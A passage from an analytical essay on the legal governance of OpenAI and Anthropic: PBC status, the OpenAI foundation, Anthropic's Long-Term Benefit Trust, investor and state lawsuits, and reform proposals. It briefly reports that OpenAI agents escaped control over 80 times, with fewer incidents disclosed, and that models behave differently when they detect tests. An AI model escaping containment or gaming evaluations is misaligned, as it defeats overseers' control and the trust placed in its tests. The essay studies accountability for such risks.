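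An attorney general is also a better plaintiff than the shareholders who can sue under section 367. The office needs no stock, loses nothing if a product is delayed, and can investigate before it sues. But nobody can force it to act. Both attorneys general are elected, have many other charities to supervise, and may hesitate to take on a large employer. A future attorney general may also care less about AI than the current ones.

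These powers come from the nonprofit's legal status, so California and Delaware would have had much the same authority if OpenAI's business had become an ordinary corporation. Neither state has comparable authority over Anthropic, which no charity controls.

### The critics' case and OpenAI's reply

Not For Private Gain, the group that campaigned against the restructuring, argued that the nonprofit held its control as a safeguard for the public, and that OpenAI had no right to give it up to make fundraising easier. The group also noted that OpenAI's old subsidiary had told its investors that the mission took precedence over any obligation to make a profit, while a PBC's board only has to balance the two.

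OpenAI replied that the nonprofit would stay in charge and that the company couldn't raise the money it needed under the old terms. It added that a large stake in a successful company would give the foundation far more to spend on its mission than donations could.

The reply is fairly strong on control. Aprill, too, thinks the settlement protects the public better than the earlier proposals did. But the reply doesn't answer the second objection. The mission still comes first on safety and security, but on everything else it is now only one of three interests. A decision about prices, or about which countries get a product, could greatly affect whether AI "benefits all of humanity" without being a safety issue. The more the foundation's spending depends on OpenAI's share price, the harder it is for the foundation to supervise the company strictly.

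The old structure also worked poorly when its board tried to use its power. On November 17, 2023, the nonprofit's directors fired Sam Altman, saying he hadn't been "consistently candid" with them. Nearly all of OpenAI's 770 employees threatened to leave for Microsoft, as Fortune (2026) recounts, and Altman returned within days. Most of the directors who had removed him then left the board.

Fortune says safety concerns were reportedly part of the reason for the firing, while an independent review attributed it to a breakdown in trust. Either way, the directors had the legal power to dismiss the chief executive but couldn't make the dismissal last. Anthropic's arrangements and the foundation's power over the new board are open to the same kind of pressure, because an AI developer can't run without its researchers, and at both companies they own valuable stock.

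### What Musk's lawsuit tested

Elon Musk sued as a private citizen to enforce OpenAI's mission. He had helped found the nonprofit and donated to it, and he argued that OpenAI and its leaders had betrayed the charitable purpose of his gifts. The case went to trial in the spring of 2026 but didn't undo the recapitalization, and in November OpenAI Group was still a PBC under the foundation's control.

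Musk sued under the law on charitable gifts and the promises that surround them. He wasn't suing as a shareholder of the PBC, and his claims didn't depend on section 365, so the trial didn't show what a PBC's directors owe the public. It did show that a wealthy donor can get as far as a trial over a charity's promises, although charity law usually leaves such disputes to the attorney general. Anthropic's outside investors bought stock rather than making a charitable gift, so they would have trouble bringing a similar case.

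### Anthropic's trust and the seven board seats

Anthropic built its main safeguard, the Long-Term Benefit Trust, without a charity. The trust has places for five trustees, and Anthropic has arranged their terms so that they have little financial interest in the company. Anthropic says in *The Long-Term Benefit Trust* that it wanted directors to have the accountability and incentives to balance profit and public benefit when its decisions have consequences far beyond the company.

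The trustees serve one-year terms and choose their own successors. Four were in office at the time of the filing, according to Lichtenberg (2026), in *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk*:

- Neil "Buddy" Shah, the chair, who runs the Clinton Health Access Initiative;
- Richard Fontaine, who runs the Center for a New American Security, a think tank;
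- Ben Bernanke, a former chairman of the Federal Reserve;
- Christopher Stubbs, a Harvard physicist who advises the government on national security.

Anthropic's trustees are distinguished, but none is known mainly for work on AI safety. Mowshowitz, a blogger who read the filing closely, writes in *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026) that the Trust looks like a good governance body and not an AI safety body. Kevin Frazier, who directs a program on AI and law at the University of Texas, told Stokel-Walker that relying on five individuals is "a gamble of sorts" on their character. Anthropic's founders helped choose the first trustees, who may therefore share the founders' commitment to the mission or be slow to oppose the founders.

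Anthropic told investors that the Trust's single Class T share generally lets the trustees elect and remove a majority of the board. Press accounts usually report this as four of seven seats, but Ortutay describes a more complicated division. The names in the last column come from *Anthropic's corporate structure* (loops, 2026), a pseudonymous post that describes the board as of October 7, shortly before Anthropic adopted the new rules.

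| Seats | Who fills them under the new rules | Directors on October 7, 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Three | The Trust | Reed Hastings, Chris Liddell, Vas Narasimhan |
| Three | Shareholders, among whom the founders have a majority of the votes | Dario Amodei, Daniela Amodei, Yasmin Razavi |
| One | The Trust nominates, but the board's nominating committee must consent | Apparently vacant since Jay Kreps resigned in May |

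The seventh director could cast the deciding vote. The Trust can appoint or remove that director only with the consent of the nominating committee, which Ortutay reports the founders are expected to control. Daniela Amodei, Anthropic's president and board chair, sits on the committee.

A listed company's nominating committee normally consists of independent directors. Anthropic is exempt because Nasdaq, where its shares trade, treats it as a "controlled company". It does so because of the Trust's power over the board, according to KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?*, which carries a Reuters report. The Trust's power therefore gave Anthropic the exemption that lets a founder help decide whether the Trust gets its fourth director.

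Stavros Gadinis, a Berkeley law professor, concludes that the Trust can hold Anthropic to its mission only up to a point. It can't make everyday decisions for the directors or executives. If the trustees disagree with them, they have to go through the trouble of removing directors, and "they may not be able to remove a majority". That seems right, because the Trust firmly controls only three of the seven seats, which lets it raise an objection but not win a vote.

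### The founders' share

Anthropic's seven co-founders hold the Class F share through Founder LLC. The share keeps its 50.1% of the general vote however much new stock Anthropic issues. If a majority of the founders can't agree on how to use it, its votes follow those of the Class A shares that the public can buy. The Class F share disappears once Founder LLC has had fewer than three of the founders in it for 90 days.

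The founders will keep these votes even if they sell or give away nearly all their other stock. Each has pledged to donate 80% of their equity, and Lichtenberg notes that a founder could give away 98% and still have a say in how Founder LLC votes.

The standard complaint about special voting shares is that people who control a company while owning little of it lose little from their mistakes. For a company with a public mission, this may be partly an advantage, because a founder who has given away most of her stock has less to gain from releasing a dangerous model. But the pledges don't reduce the founders' financial interest until they make the gifts, and at the time of the listing each still owned about 240 million shares.

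KSL quotes Anthropic's argument that the co-founders are "distinctly equipped to be stewards of our mission". The best case for the Class F share is that the trustees might be timid, badly informed or wrong. Founders who have worked on AI for years may understand a safety problem better than part-time outsiders, and their votes keep impatient investors from taking over the shareholder-elected seats. The case against it is that the founders also run the company, and they now have the votes to resist the Trust that was supposed to check them.

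Special voting shares are common. In 2025, 15 of the 31 technology companies that went public in the United States had more than one class of stock, according to figures Lichtenberg quotes from Jay Ritter, a finance professor at the University of Florida. The Class T share is rarer in that it gives power to people with no financial interest in the company.

### Who can change the rules or overrule the Trust

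In 2023, a large enough majority of Anthropic's stockholders could amend the Trust's powers without the trustees' consent, according to Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance's *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (2023). The essay described this as a failsafe against the trustees, but critics thought it might leave the Trust with no real power, as the title of *Maybe Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is powerless* suggests. The Forum essay also noted that the trust agreement could be enforced by the company and by groups of stockholders who had held a large enough stake for long enough, but it did not include the public, for whose benefit the Trust exists.

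According to loops, the certificate of incorporation that Anthropic adopted in September 2026 contained no override. Converting the Class T share into ordinary stock required the Trust's consent and large majorities of several classes of shares. loops assumed that any override was in the trust agreement, which was not public.

Since Anthropic's October filing, outside investors, who worried the critics in 2023, seem to matter much less than insiders. Mowshowitz reads the filing as letting the founders overrule the Trust if the employees join them. The employees' Class E shares carry votes on what *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude* (Popular AI, 2026) calls specified protections. *Anthropic seeks 50.1% voting control for co-founders ahead of IPO* (Business Standard, 2026) had reported earlier that the planned shares would serve as a tie-breaker on some corporate issues.

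The employees' vote would be a good check if the founders wanted to weaken the Trust and the staff, many of whom joined Anthropic because of its mission, did not. But if founders and employees took the same side over a delayed release, as the Harvard law professor Roberto Tallarita thinks they might, the employees would also be an interested party and their vote would not be much of a check.

There is also an argument for an override. Jesse Fried, another Harvard law professor, criticizes mission guardians whom nobody can easily remove. His example is Ben & Jerry's, an ice cream maker that kept an independent board to protect its social mission after Unilever bought it. That board's decisions led several states to sell almost $1 billion of pension fund holdings. Fried told Fortune that the directors "could do whatever they wanted", however much damage they did to Unilever. Anthropic's structure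 avoids this danger, but it lets the people being supervised help remove the body that supervises them.

PBC status is protected separately. Under Delaware's default rule, the founders' 50.1% would be enough to approve dropping it, but the board must propose the change first. For that, the founders would need the vote of a fourth director in addition to the three whom shareholders elect. The directors chosen by the Trust could therefore block the change if they all opposed it and the seventh director joined them. The actual rules are probably stricter, since Stokel-Walker reports that changing Anthropic's structure requires substantial agreement from several parties.

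At OpenAI, the foundation can block an exit without any other shareholder's help, because it can replace a board that proposes one. If it agreed to the exit, it would have to explain its decision to the attorneys general.

Anthropic's filing also provides for the founders' departure. Once the Class F share is gone, the directors will serve staggered three-year terms, so only about a third will come up for election each year. That would slow any investor trying to take over the board. Mowshowitz expects the Trust to run Anthropic from then on. KSL adds that if the Class T share reached someone with no commitment to the mission, the directors would still have to follow the provisions on the company's public benefit.

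### What Anthropic told investors

On the cover of its registration statement, Anthropic calls its capital and governance structure "novel" and tells buyers about the balancing duty, but it doesn't promise that any of the three interests will come first.

Lichtenberg quotes the filing's warning that Class A holders "generally will not be able to affect the outcome of any matter" that shareholders decide. A dissatisfied investor's main choices are therefore to sell or to sue. The listing allows anyone with $2 million of stock to sue over the balance, but section 365 protects the directors whether the plaintiff wants more profit or more safety.

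These disclosures help the mission a little. An investor who complains that Anthropic gave up revenue will have to explain why she bought shares after reading the warning. But the filing makes the company sound fairly conventional. Mowshowitz thinks it plays down both the danger of AI and Anthropic's willingness to make real sacrifices for safety. He also infers from it that Anthropic won't slow down on its own and wants the whole industry to move together. If he is right, investors have been told to expect a company that balances its interests but doesn't often put its mission first when doing so is expensive.

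### One risky release at each company

Suppose OpenAI had built the model from the earlier example, which can guide an amateur through breaking into a hospital's network, and its safety team wanted three more months to fix the filters. An internal Safety Advisory Group would assess the model and recommend safeguards, and the chief executive or a deputy would decide whether to release it. The foundation's Safety and Security Committee could then halt the release, whatever the PBC's board thought about the lost revenue.

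On paper, this is the strongest safeguard at either company, because a small group can impose the delay without replacing a director or going to court. But the committee has to find out about the problem and be willing to act. Its record is hard to judge from outside, and Aprill points out that OpenAI doesn't have to publish much about how it governs itself.

Anthropic's Trust couldn't order the delay. Popular AI reports that the filing expressly denies the trustees authority over daily management or strategy. Bilanz's *Wer bei Anthropic vor dem Börsengang wirklich mitbestimmt* (2026), published before the filing, said the Trust could stop company decisions, but that looks too strong for a product release. Frazier told Stokel-Walker he hadn't seen an explicit rule sending such releases to the board.

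If the release reached the board, the three directors chosen by the Trust would need one more vote, which the seventh director might provide. If that seat were empty, the board could split three to three. The September certificate let the chief executive break ties, and if the new certificate kept that rule, a vacancy would favor Dario Amodei's side. The Trust therefore has a strong reason to fill the seat quickly, and the nominating committee has less.

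OpenAI gave its foundation more power than Anthropic gave its trustees, but also a large financial interest in the company. The trustees have the advantage of almost no financial interest in Anthropic. A delay that reduced the company's value by $10 billion would cost them nothing, so they can judge the risk to the hospitals without thinking about their own budget.

### If the companies gave up PBC status but kept the rest

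If OpenAI Group became an ordinary Delaware corporation and nothing else changed, the foundation would still appoint the directors. The committee could still halt a release, because it belongs to the nonprofit. The attorneys general would keep their powers under charity law, and OpenAI would still have to send them notices and annual reports, although the conversion might well break the agreement.

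If OpenAI became an ordinary corporation, its directors would lose their clearest legal protection. Microsoft or another investor could argue that the board of an ordinary corporation must try to increase the company's value for its stockholders, and that OpenAI's directors had openly sacrificed that value. *McRitchie v. Zuckerberg* suggests that OpenAI could write its own clause to redirect the directors' duties. The rule on safety and security might survive as such a clause, but OpenAI might have to defend it in court. The lost protection would matter most if someone offered to buy the company.

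Anthropic would lose more. The Trust could still choose directors who care about safety, but they would owe the same duties as any other directors and would have to present a three-month delay as good for the shareholders. They could usually do that, but they couldn't safely say that the delay was right whatever it cost.

The Trust affects who sits on Anthropic's board, and PBC status allows those directors to act on the mission openly. Electing conscientious directors would achieve less if the law required them to serve only the shareholders. OpenAI can rely partly on its nonprofit's legal duties for the same purpose, but Anthropic has no equivalent.

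Losing benefit corporation status would weaken enforcement only slightly at either company. Shareholders could no longer sue over how the board balances competing interests, but those suits are hard to win and rarely lead to damages, and no shareholder is known to have brought one against either company. The requirement to report to shareholders every two years would also end, but OpenAI has promised the state a public report and Anthropic publishes one by choice.

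### If they kept only the status

If both companies remained PBCs but canceled the special shares, the Trust, the foundation's control and the agreements with the states, their charters would still contain the same missions, and their directors would still have to balance the same three interests. Either board could lawfully delay the risky model or release it.

The shareholders would then decide what kind of board to have. OpenAI's foundation would be a large minority shareholder, and Microsoft and the other investors could outvote it. At Anthropic, the seven founders' ordinary stock makes up roughly a tenth of the company. They would have a somewhat larger share of the votes, because Amazon and Google hold mainly non-voting stock, but they would still be well short of a majority.

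Investors who wanted faster releases could elect directors who agreed with them. Those directors could satisfy the balancing duty by discussing the hospitals before they voted. If the duty got in their way, they could propose dropping it, and an ordinary majority of the voting shares could approve. Etsy's shareholders ended its plan for PBC status in much this way, and xAI gave up its status even under Nevada's stricter rule.

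The status alone would therefore protect the mission only as long as the shareholders supported it, which is also what Fisch and Davidoff Solomon concluded about listed PBCs. It would still help a board that had its shareholders' trust. For instance, a founder with a majority of the ordinary stock could use the status to refuse a high bid from a careless buyer. But the public would have no recourse under the status against a founder who changed his mind about the mission.

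### Whether any structure can resist the need for money

Lévesque doubts that these differences in structure affect what the companies do. Lévesque compares Google, OpenAI and Anthropic and finds that all three "ultimately move to the beat of the market" and resolve conflicts in favor of financial interest. This is because AI is expensive, and a company that has to keep raising money must keep investors interested, whoever elects its board.

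Anthropic's finances fit this argument. It had an operating loss of $1.26 billion on revenue of $33.2 billion in the first nine months of 2026. The Irish Times' *After Anthropic’s public debut, will questions be asked about its unique structure?* (2026) says the company is expected to spend its first years on the stock market asking investors for patience while it burns billions of dollars. According to Zinner's *Anthropic After the IPO* (2026), Anthropic estimated that it would net about $117 billion from the listing and a simultaneous private stock sale. Mowshowitz puts its cash before the listing at $131 billion and its commitments to buy computing power at roughly $800 billion. Together, these sums would cover less than a third of the commitments, so the rest must come from customers, lenders or new investors.

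Despite the founders' votes, investors who can't elect a director can still refuse to buy the next issue of shares, and a low share price makes it harder to keep employees who are paid partly in stock. The listing does give Anthropic some leeway, because the company keeps the money it has raised even if its shares fall.

But Lévesque's conclusion is too sweeping if it means that companies always put money first. Anthropic refused the Department of War's contract, which led to its designation as a supply-chain risk. The refusal doesn't prove that the Trust or PBC status was decisive, but it shows that at least one of these companies has accepted a large and immediate cost for a principle it had stated.

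Gadinis doubts the Trust's power to remove directors, and Tallarita worries about the influence of stock ownership. These claims are narrower and easier to test. Both could be checked the first time the trustees want to hold back a model that the founders want to sell. Cornell professor Sarah Kreps similarly told Ortutay that the real test comes when the public benefit "becomes costly". No public account yet describes the Trust removing a director, or OpenAI's committee halting a release, against management's wishes.

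## Other ways the law could hold a company to its stated benefit

OpenAI's foundation and Anthropic's trustees can act only through the companies they oversee. Investors, customers and state officials can go to court over what a company has told people about its mission, using laws that apply to every business. These laws mostly punish false statements and broken agreements, so they work best against a company that has been specific in what it said or agreed to. They don't require a company to benefit the public.

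### Securities fraud

Under Rule 10b-5 of the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), people who bought or sold a company's stock can sue if it misled them about something important to investors. They must show that the company knew its statement was false or was reckless about whether it was true, that they relied on the statement, and that they lost money as a result. Buyers in a public offering have an easier claim under section 11 of the Securities Act of 1933, which makes the company liable for a material falsehood in the registration statement even if it was an honest mistake. One share is enough for either kind of suit, whereas a suit over Anthropic's balancing duty requires owning $2 million of its stock. The SEC can also sue, without proving that anyone lost money.

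The usual defense to a claim over a mission statement is puffery, meaning that the statement was too vague or boastful for a reasonable investor to rely on. Stavros Gadinis's conference slides, *The Law of the Corporation as AI Law* (2026), describe how judges have applied this defense to Tesla and General Motors. A federal court in California held that Tesla's phrases "absurdly safe" and "superhuman", and its description of safety as "paramount", were puffery, and an appeals court agreed in December 2025. In a suit against General Motors over Cruise, its robotaxi business, a judge dismissed investors' complaint about the phrase "fully driverless" but let them sue over the claim that Cruise had taken the "human out of the loop". Investors could test that claim because remote operators had been stepping in every four or five miles.

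An investor is very unlikely to win a suit over a mission statement alone. Anthropic's promise to develop AI "responsibly" is about as vague as Tesla's "paramount", and OpenAI's mission to benefit "all of humanity" is even vaguer. Google featured its motto, "Don't Be Evil", in its 2004 prospectus, but Ortutay notes that the words weren't legally binding.

But Anthropic's prospectus also makes claims that an investor could check. In it, the company states that a Frontier Red Team analyzes each model before release for abilities that could help cyberattackers (Sharma, 2026, *Anthropic's IPO filing raises a costly question*). Suppose Anthropic had built the model that can guide an amateur through breaking into a hospital's network, and was already skipping this analysis when it filed the prospectus. Anthropic could not defend the statement as puffery, because it would have misstated a fact.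 If it began skipping the analysis a year later, the statement would have been true when Anthropic filed the prospectus, and investors would need a later false statement to sue over.

Even a successful claim protects investors rather than hospitals. Investors would probably sue only after an attack had lowered the share price, and they would keep the damages. If the company made more money by breaking its word, they would have no loss to claim. The risk of lawsuits can also lead companies to disclose less. According to the slides, Meta's entire AI risk warning for 2025 was one sentence, in which it admitted that its AI initiatives might not succeed.

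Investors and regulators have brought several cases over exaggerated claims about AI. The largest settlement listed in the slides is the $30 million that Cerence paid in December 2024 after overstating how widely carmakers had adopted its voice assistant. In 2025 the SEC and federal prosecutors brought fraud cases over Nate, a shopping app that had raised $42 million for its AI while contract workers filled orders by hand. Nate was a private company, so a developer doesn't have to be publicly traded to face such a case.

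Benefit corporations are not exempt from securities law. In 2021, investors sued AppHarvest, a public benefit corporation that grew tomatoes in Kentucky greenhouses, but they complained about its productivity, not its public benefit. No securities suit over an AI developer's stated public benefit is publicly known. As of early December 2026, Anthropic's shares had been trading for only about two weeks.

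In *Coming Soon*, a summary of the AI Now Institute's report on AI developers' missions, Lévesque (2026) includes securities law and shareholder activism among the tools that outsiders can use once a developer is listed. At Anthropic, the founders' 50.1% of the general vote can defeat most resolutions, so activists there would have to rely on publicity. Lévesque also expects a listing to weaken a company's incentive to put its mission above profit, so outsiders would need these tools more after a listing than before.

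### Rules against deceiving customers

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) can act against any business whose claims are likely to mislead reasonable consumers about something that affects their choices. Only the FTC can enforce this federal rule, and it usually can't fine a company for a first violation. State attorneys general enforce similar state laws, which often let customers sue as well. *Where AI Regulation Stands Today Part 2* (2026), a note by the law firm Benesch, finds that state attorneys general, not federal regulators, are leading enforcement against AI companies.

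Florida has come closest to suing an AI developer over its mission. The *Complaint* (Florida Attorney General's Office, 2026), filed on June 1, names OpenAI Group PBC, several related companies and Sam Altman. It quotes OpenAI's statement that safety is "core to our mission" and lists this professed dedication to safety among the company's deceptions. Florida must show that a representation was likely to mislead a consumer acting reasonably, to the consumer's detriment. To obtain penalties of up to $10,000 per violation, it must also show that OpenAI knew or should have known that its conduct was unfair or deceptive.

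OpenAI can argue puffery here too. But Florida's case also includes more definite statements, such as "ChatGPT helps keep teens safe by default", so a judge could reject the part about the mission and still let the rest go to trial.

California relied on more specific statements when it sued the OpenAI Foundation and OpenAI Group PBC on November 16, 2026, over the attack on Hugging Face. Its *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that OpenAI told the public it tested models in secure environments under constant oversight, while it ignored or missed signs that the models were escaping. The complaint also alleges that OpenAI broke its internal policies. According to Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026), OpenAI admitted to investigators that it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times, but had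 publicly disclosed only 27 of these incidents.

California wants a court to order OpenAI to stop the unlawful practices, pay restitution and give up any profits from them. It also seeks $2,500 from each defendant for each violation. If a judge counted 80 incidents as 80 violations, the two defendants would together owe $400,000, which is trivial for OpenAI. If the judge instead counted a million misled customers as a million violations, the defendants would owe $5 billion.

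California is asking for orders that would do far more than the order to reconsider that a shareholder might win under section 365. They could also protect people who have never used ChatGPT, because California is suing over public nuisance too, which means interference with rights that a whole community shares. Neither state is known to have won a judgment yet. Both sued under laws that apply to every business, so they could have brought much the same cases if OpenAI Group had been an ordinary corporation.

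In 2021, customers also used these laws to sue Vital Farms, a listed PBC that sells eggs, alleging that it had misled them about how humanely it treated its hens. The claim was closely related to the company's stated purpose of ethical food, but it was based on what Vital Farms had told shoppers, not on its charter. Customers have little basis for suing under these laws if a company mentions its public benefit only in its charter.

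### Contracts

A contract can be much more specific than a charter. The parties can enforce it without owning stock, and so can an outsider they clearly meant to benefit. The plaintiff must prove that the company made a promise and broke it, and to recover damages must usually prove a loss as well. Suppose a hospital chain licenses the risky model for its own security team. It could insist on a contract that requires the developer's filters to fail no more than one time in a thousand and lets the chain cancel if they fail more often.

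Sharma similarly recommends that companies buying AI negotiate for notice when the developer materially changes a promised protection, a right to have problems fixed and, where feasible, a way out of the contract. This suits large customers, since everyone else has to accept the developer's terms. It doesn't help a hospital that suffers an attack but has never dealt with the developer.

Anthropic's trust agreement is also a contract about the mission, but very few investors can enforce it. Sharma reports that an investor or group must have held at least 10% of the votes for a year and must keep them until the lawsuit ends. That percentage excludes the trustees' shares and the founders' Class F share. At Anthropic's first closing price, such a stake would cost tens of billions of dollars, and nobody who bought at the listing could qualify before November 2027. The trustees, the company and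 the founders can enforce the agreement separately.

Attempts to enforce an AI developer's mission as a private promise have had little success so far. In May 2026, a jury found against Musk in his suit over OpenAI's mission, according to Fortune.

### Stricter forms in Britain, France and Italy

Three European countries have given someone outside the company a part in checking its public purpose.

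| | UK community interest company | French *société à mission* | Italian *società benefit* |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outside check | A regulator reviews the application and yearly reports | An independent body verifies progress | The competition authority can investigate |
| Who can act | The regulator | The public prosecutor or any interested person | The competition authority |
| Main sanction | New directors, a manager or winding up | Loss of the title | Fines and orders to stop |
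| Limit on investors' profits | Yes | No | No |
| Return to ordinary status | Not allowed | By shareholder vote | By shareholder vote |

Britain created the community interest company in the Companies (Audit, Investigations and Community Enterprise) Act 2004. A regulator approves a company only if a reasonable person might think its activities benefit the community. An asset lock stops the company from giving its property to its owners, but the company may sell assets at full value or pass them to a charity or another community interest company. Dividends can't exceed 35% of the profits available for distribution. The regulator can sue in the company's name, remove directors, appoint a manager and ask a court to wind the company up. It describes its approach as "light touch" and has seldom used its strongest powers, although the register holds tens of thousands of companies, most of them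 small.

The asset lock is better than anything in Delaware or Nevada law at limiting how a company can leave its legal form. A community interest company can become a charity or dissolve, but its owners can't vote to turn it into an ordinary company and keep its assets. xAI could not have left this form the way it left Nevada's benefit corporation form.

Investors in a community interest company can't share fully in its growth. OpenAI had trouble raising money even under a far more generous cap, which let its first investors earn up to 100 times their money. According to the Florida Attorney General's Office, half of a $40 billion investment from SoftBank depended on OpenAI's lifting that cap. An AI developer that needs this much money could hardly raise it as a community interest company.

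Under France's PACTE law of 2019, a *société à mission*, or mission company, writes a purpose and social and environmental objectives into its articles. The law does not limit its profits. A mission committee, separate from the board and including at least one employee, monitors progress and reports every year. Small companies may appoint one person instead. An accredited independent body checks whether the company is meeting its objectives, usually every two years, and the company must publish the findings.

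If the verifier finds that the company has missed an objective, the public prosecutor or any interested person can ask a court to order it to stop using the title. The hospitals could perhaps qualify as interested persons, whereas they can't sue under section 367. But the order wouldn't require the company to do anything for them, and it wouldn't hurt a company that no longer wants the title. The court procedure appears to have had little use so far, so the verifier's published verdict is probably more important.

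Danone, the food company, adopted the form in 2020 with more than 99% of votes cast in favor. Less than a year later, its board removed Emmanuel Faber, the chief executive who had championed the change, after activist investors complained about the company's performance. Danone kept the title. Much like PBC status, the form did not change investors' power over management.

Italy adopted its *società benefit*, or benefit company, in Law 208 of 2015. Like an American benefit corporation, the company must balance interests and produce a yearly report based on an outside standard, but it must also appoint someone responsible for the benefit. If the company doesn't pursue its stated benefit, the competition authority can treat the failure as misleading advertising or an unfair commercial practice. Florida is using the same kind of law against OpenAI's claims about safety.

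The Italian authority can open a case on its own initiative, without waiting for a company's board to cooperate. But the law gave it no new money for this work, and it is not publicly known to have fined a company for neglecting its stated benefit. Fines under the consumer code are normally capped at €10 million, an amount Anthropic earned about every two hours on average in the first nine months of 2026.

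### Proposals for reform

American states could borrow some of these features. One proposal is to let the attorney general enforce a benefit corporation's duties, as attorneys general already do for charities. A public official can move quickly. In the California case, Attorney General Rob Bonta sued less than seven weeks after serving OpenAI with a subpoena, and a shareholder might need longer than that to get the board's minutes. But the public can only ask an official to act. In May 2026 EyesOnOpenAI (2026), a coalition of more than 50 labor, philanthropic and civic organizations, urged Bonta to revisit his agreement with OpenAI. His lawsuit six months later concerned cybersecurity, not the restructuring.

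The main objection to this proposal is that words like "responsibly" and "balance" would give an attorney general as much freedom as they now give directors. An official who disliked a company's politics could sue over almost any decision. A company operating nationwide might also face officials from 50 states with different ideas of the public good. Limiting the power to the state of incorporation would solve the second problem, but it would make Delaware responsible for most of the large PBCs, and Delaware has reason to be lenient with companies that pay it fees and could move elsewhere.

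The law could also let a designated guardian, such as a hospital association or a safety nonprofit, sue on behalf of the people a company affects. Jesse Fried objected that nobody could easily remove the guardians at Ben & Jerry's. That objection is weaker here, because this guardian could only sue, and a judge would decide whether it was right. The bigger concern is that the guardian would keep losing, because section 365(b) protects directors no matter who sues. A guardian would therefore need a more definite promise to enforce.

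### An independent evaluator

Any plaintiff also needs to know what happened inside the company. In October 2026, Berkeley Law professor Gadinis argued that monitoring is the weak point in Anthropic's governance, and that its mission needs an independent evaluator as well as sincere founders and a trust. He praises the company for writing its own safety rules and explaining its decisions, but notes that in corporate scandals from Equity Funding in 1973 to FTX in 2022, insiders knew about the trouble well before outsiders did. AI makes this problem worse. Anthropic warns that its models have behaved differently when they detect a test, that its monitoring doesn't cover every use, and that it may lose sight of its own processes as Claude writes most of its code.

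Anthropic has started to bring in outside evaluators. Its *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) says that Accenture staff will work inside the company with access comparable to an employee's, follow decisions about models and check whether Anthropic keeps its safety commitments. Each company expects to invest at least $1 billion in this over five years. *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), also from Anthropic, says that a team from METR, a nonprofit that tests advanced models, has similar access and will publish its risk assessments.

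Under the hospital model, an evaluator could see the testers' findings before the release and tell the public that the filters failed one time in fifty. Directors couldn't then say that nobody had warned them, and a shareholder wouldn't have to fight for the records. Nevada's third-party standard, which a company applies to itself, does much less. The evaluator still couldn't stop the release, and might have to withhold details that would help attackers.

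Funding is the obvious weakness of outside assessment. *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Anthropic will pay Accenture, though Anthropic concedes that pooled or government funding would be better. Anthropic also says that evaluators should not own shares in the company they evaluate, but an evaluator without shares can still fear losing a large client. Anthropic accepts that there are no standards yet for what evaluators may see or how they should report. A law requiring outside assessment today would have to create those standards, and poor ones could reduce the assessment to a checklist. In the meantime, companies could let someone other than management hire and dismiss the evaluator. At Anthropic, the Trust would be a sensible choice.

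### Notice and a harder exit

A rule requiring public notice before a company drops its benefit status would put little burden on companies. Under such a rule, the public would have learned of xAI's exit before it happened instead of 15 months afterward. OpenAI has already accepted a similar condition from California and Delaware. A company that has advertised a public commitment can reasonably be expected to say when it is ending it, though companies might object that an announcement could upset a confidential funding round or merger. Notice wouldn't stop the owners from going ahead.

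Requiring a higher shareholder vote could stop a company from dropping its benefit status, but only if someone who wants to keep the status holds enough shares to block the change. Delaware's 90% rule for joining helped keep large companies out, and making it very hard to leave could have the same effect. It could also leave a company stuck with a badly written mission. A workable compromise would make dropping the status hard and rewording the benefit somewhat easier, with an independent body approving any new wording.

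Some scholars doubt that such changes to company law would be enough. *Artificial Intelligence Developments in the Law*, a chapter in the Harvard Law Review, predicts that corporate governance tools will keep failing to prevent "amoral drift" at companies like OpenAI and Anthropic. It suggests that the biggest threat to their missions may come from the technology industry around them rather than from traditional shareholders. Altman's return to OpenAI in 2023, after nearly all the staff threatened to leave, is consistent with this view. A stricter vote requirement for giving up benefit status would not have helped that week, because nobody was trying to change the charter.

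### What a company could adopt now

Companies don't have to wait for legislators to make most of these changes.

| Reform | Delaware PBC | Nevada benefit corporation |
|---|---|---|
| Enforcement by the attorney general | Needs a new law or a separate agreement | Needs a new law or a separate agreement |
| A guardian that can sue | By giving it enough stock | By naming it in the articles or bylaws |
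| Outside assessment | By charter or bylaws | By charter or bylaws |
| Public notice before exit | By charter | By charter |
| Harder exit vote | By charter | By charter, above the existing two-thirds |

Under the Nevada Legislature's *Chapter 78B* (2026), a company could name a guardian as an extra plaintiff and also give a specific benefit priority. The guardian would then have both a right to sue and a firmer promise to enforce. Owners could later remove the guardian, so the articles should also require the guardian's consent to any such change.

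In Delaware, a listed company could give a safety nonprofit $3 million of its stock. The nonprofit would then hold more than the $2 million minimum for bringing a suit under section 367, with some room for a fall in the share price. Anthropic could do this now. In an unlisted company, the nonprofit would need 2% of the shares, so giving it a special share with a veto over exit would be more realistic.

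The most useful change might be to move an existing promise into the charter. According to Sharma, Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy requires both the board and the Trust to explicitly approve a risk report when the company's case for going ahead relies heavily on the argument that its systems add little to the risk that other developers' AI already poses. A developer would probably use that argument to release the hospital model before a competitor did. The company can rewrite the rule while it is only in a policy, but in the charter it would bind the directors until shareholders amended it. A judge could also tell whether the Trust had approved the report.
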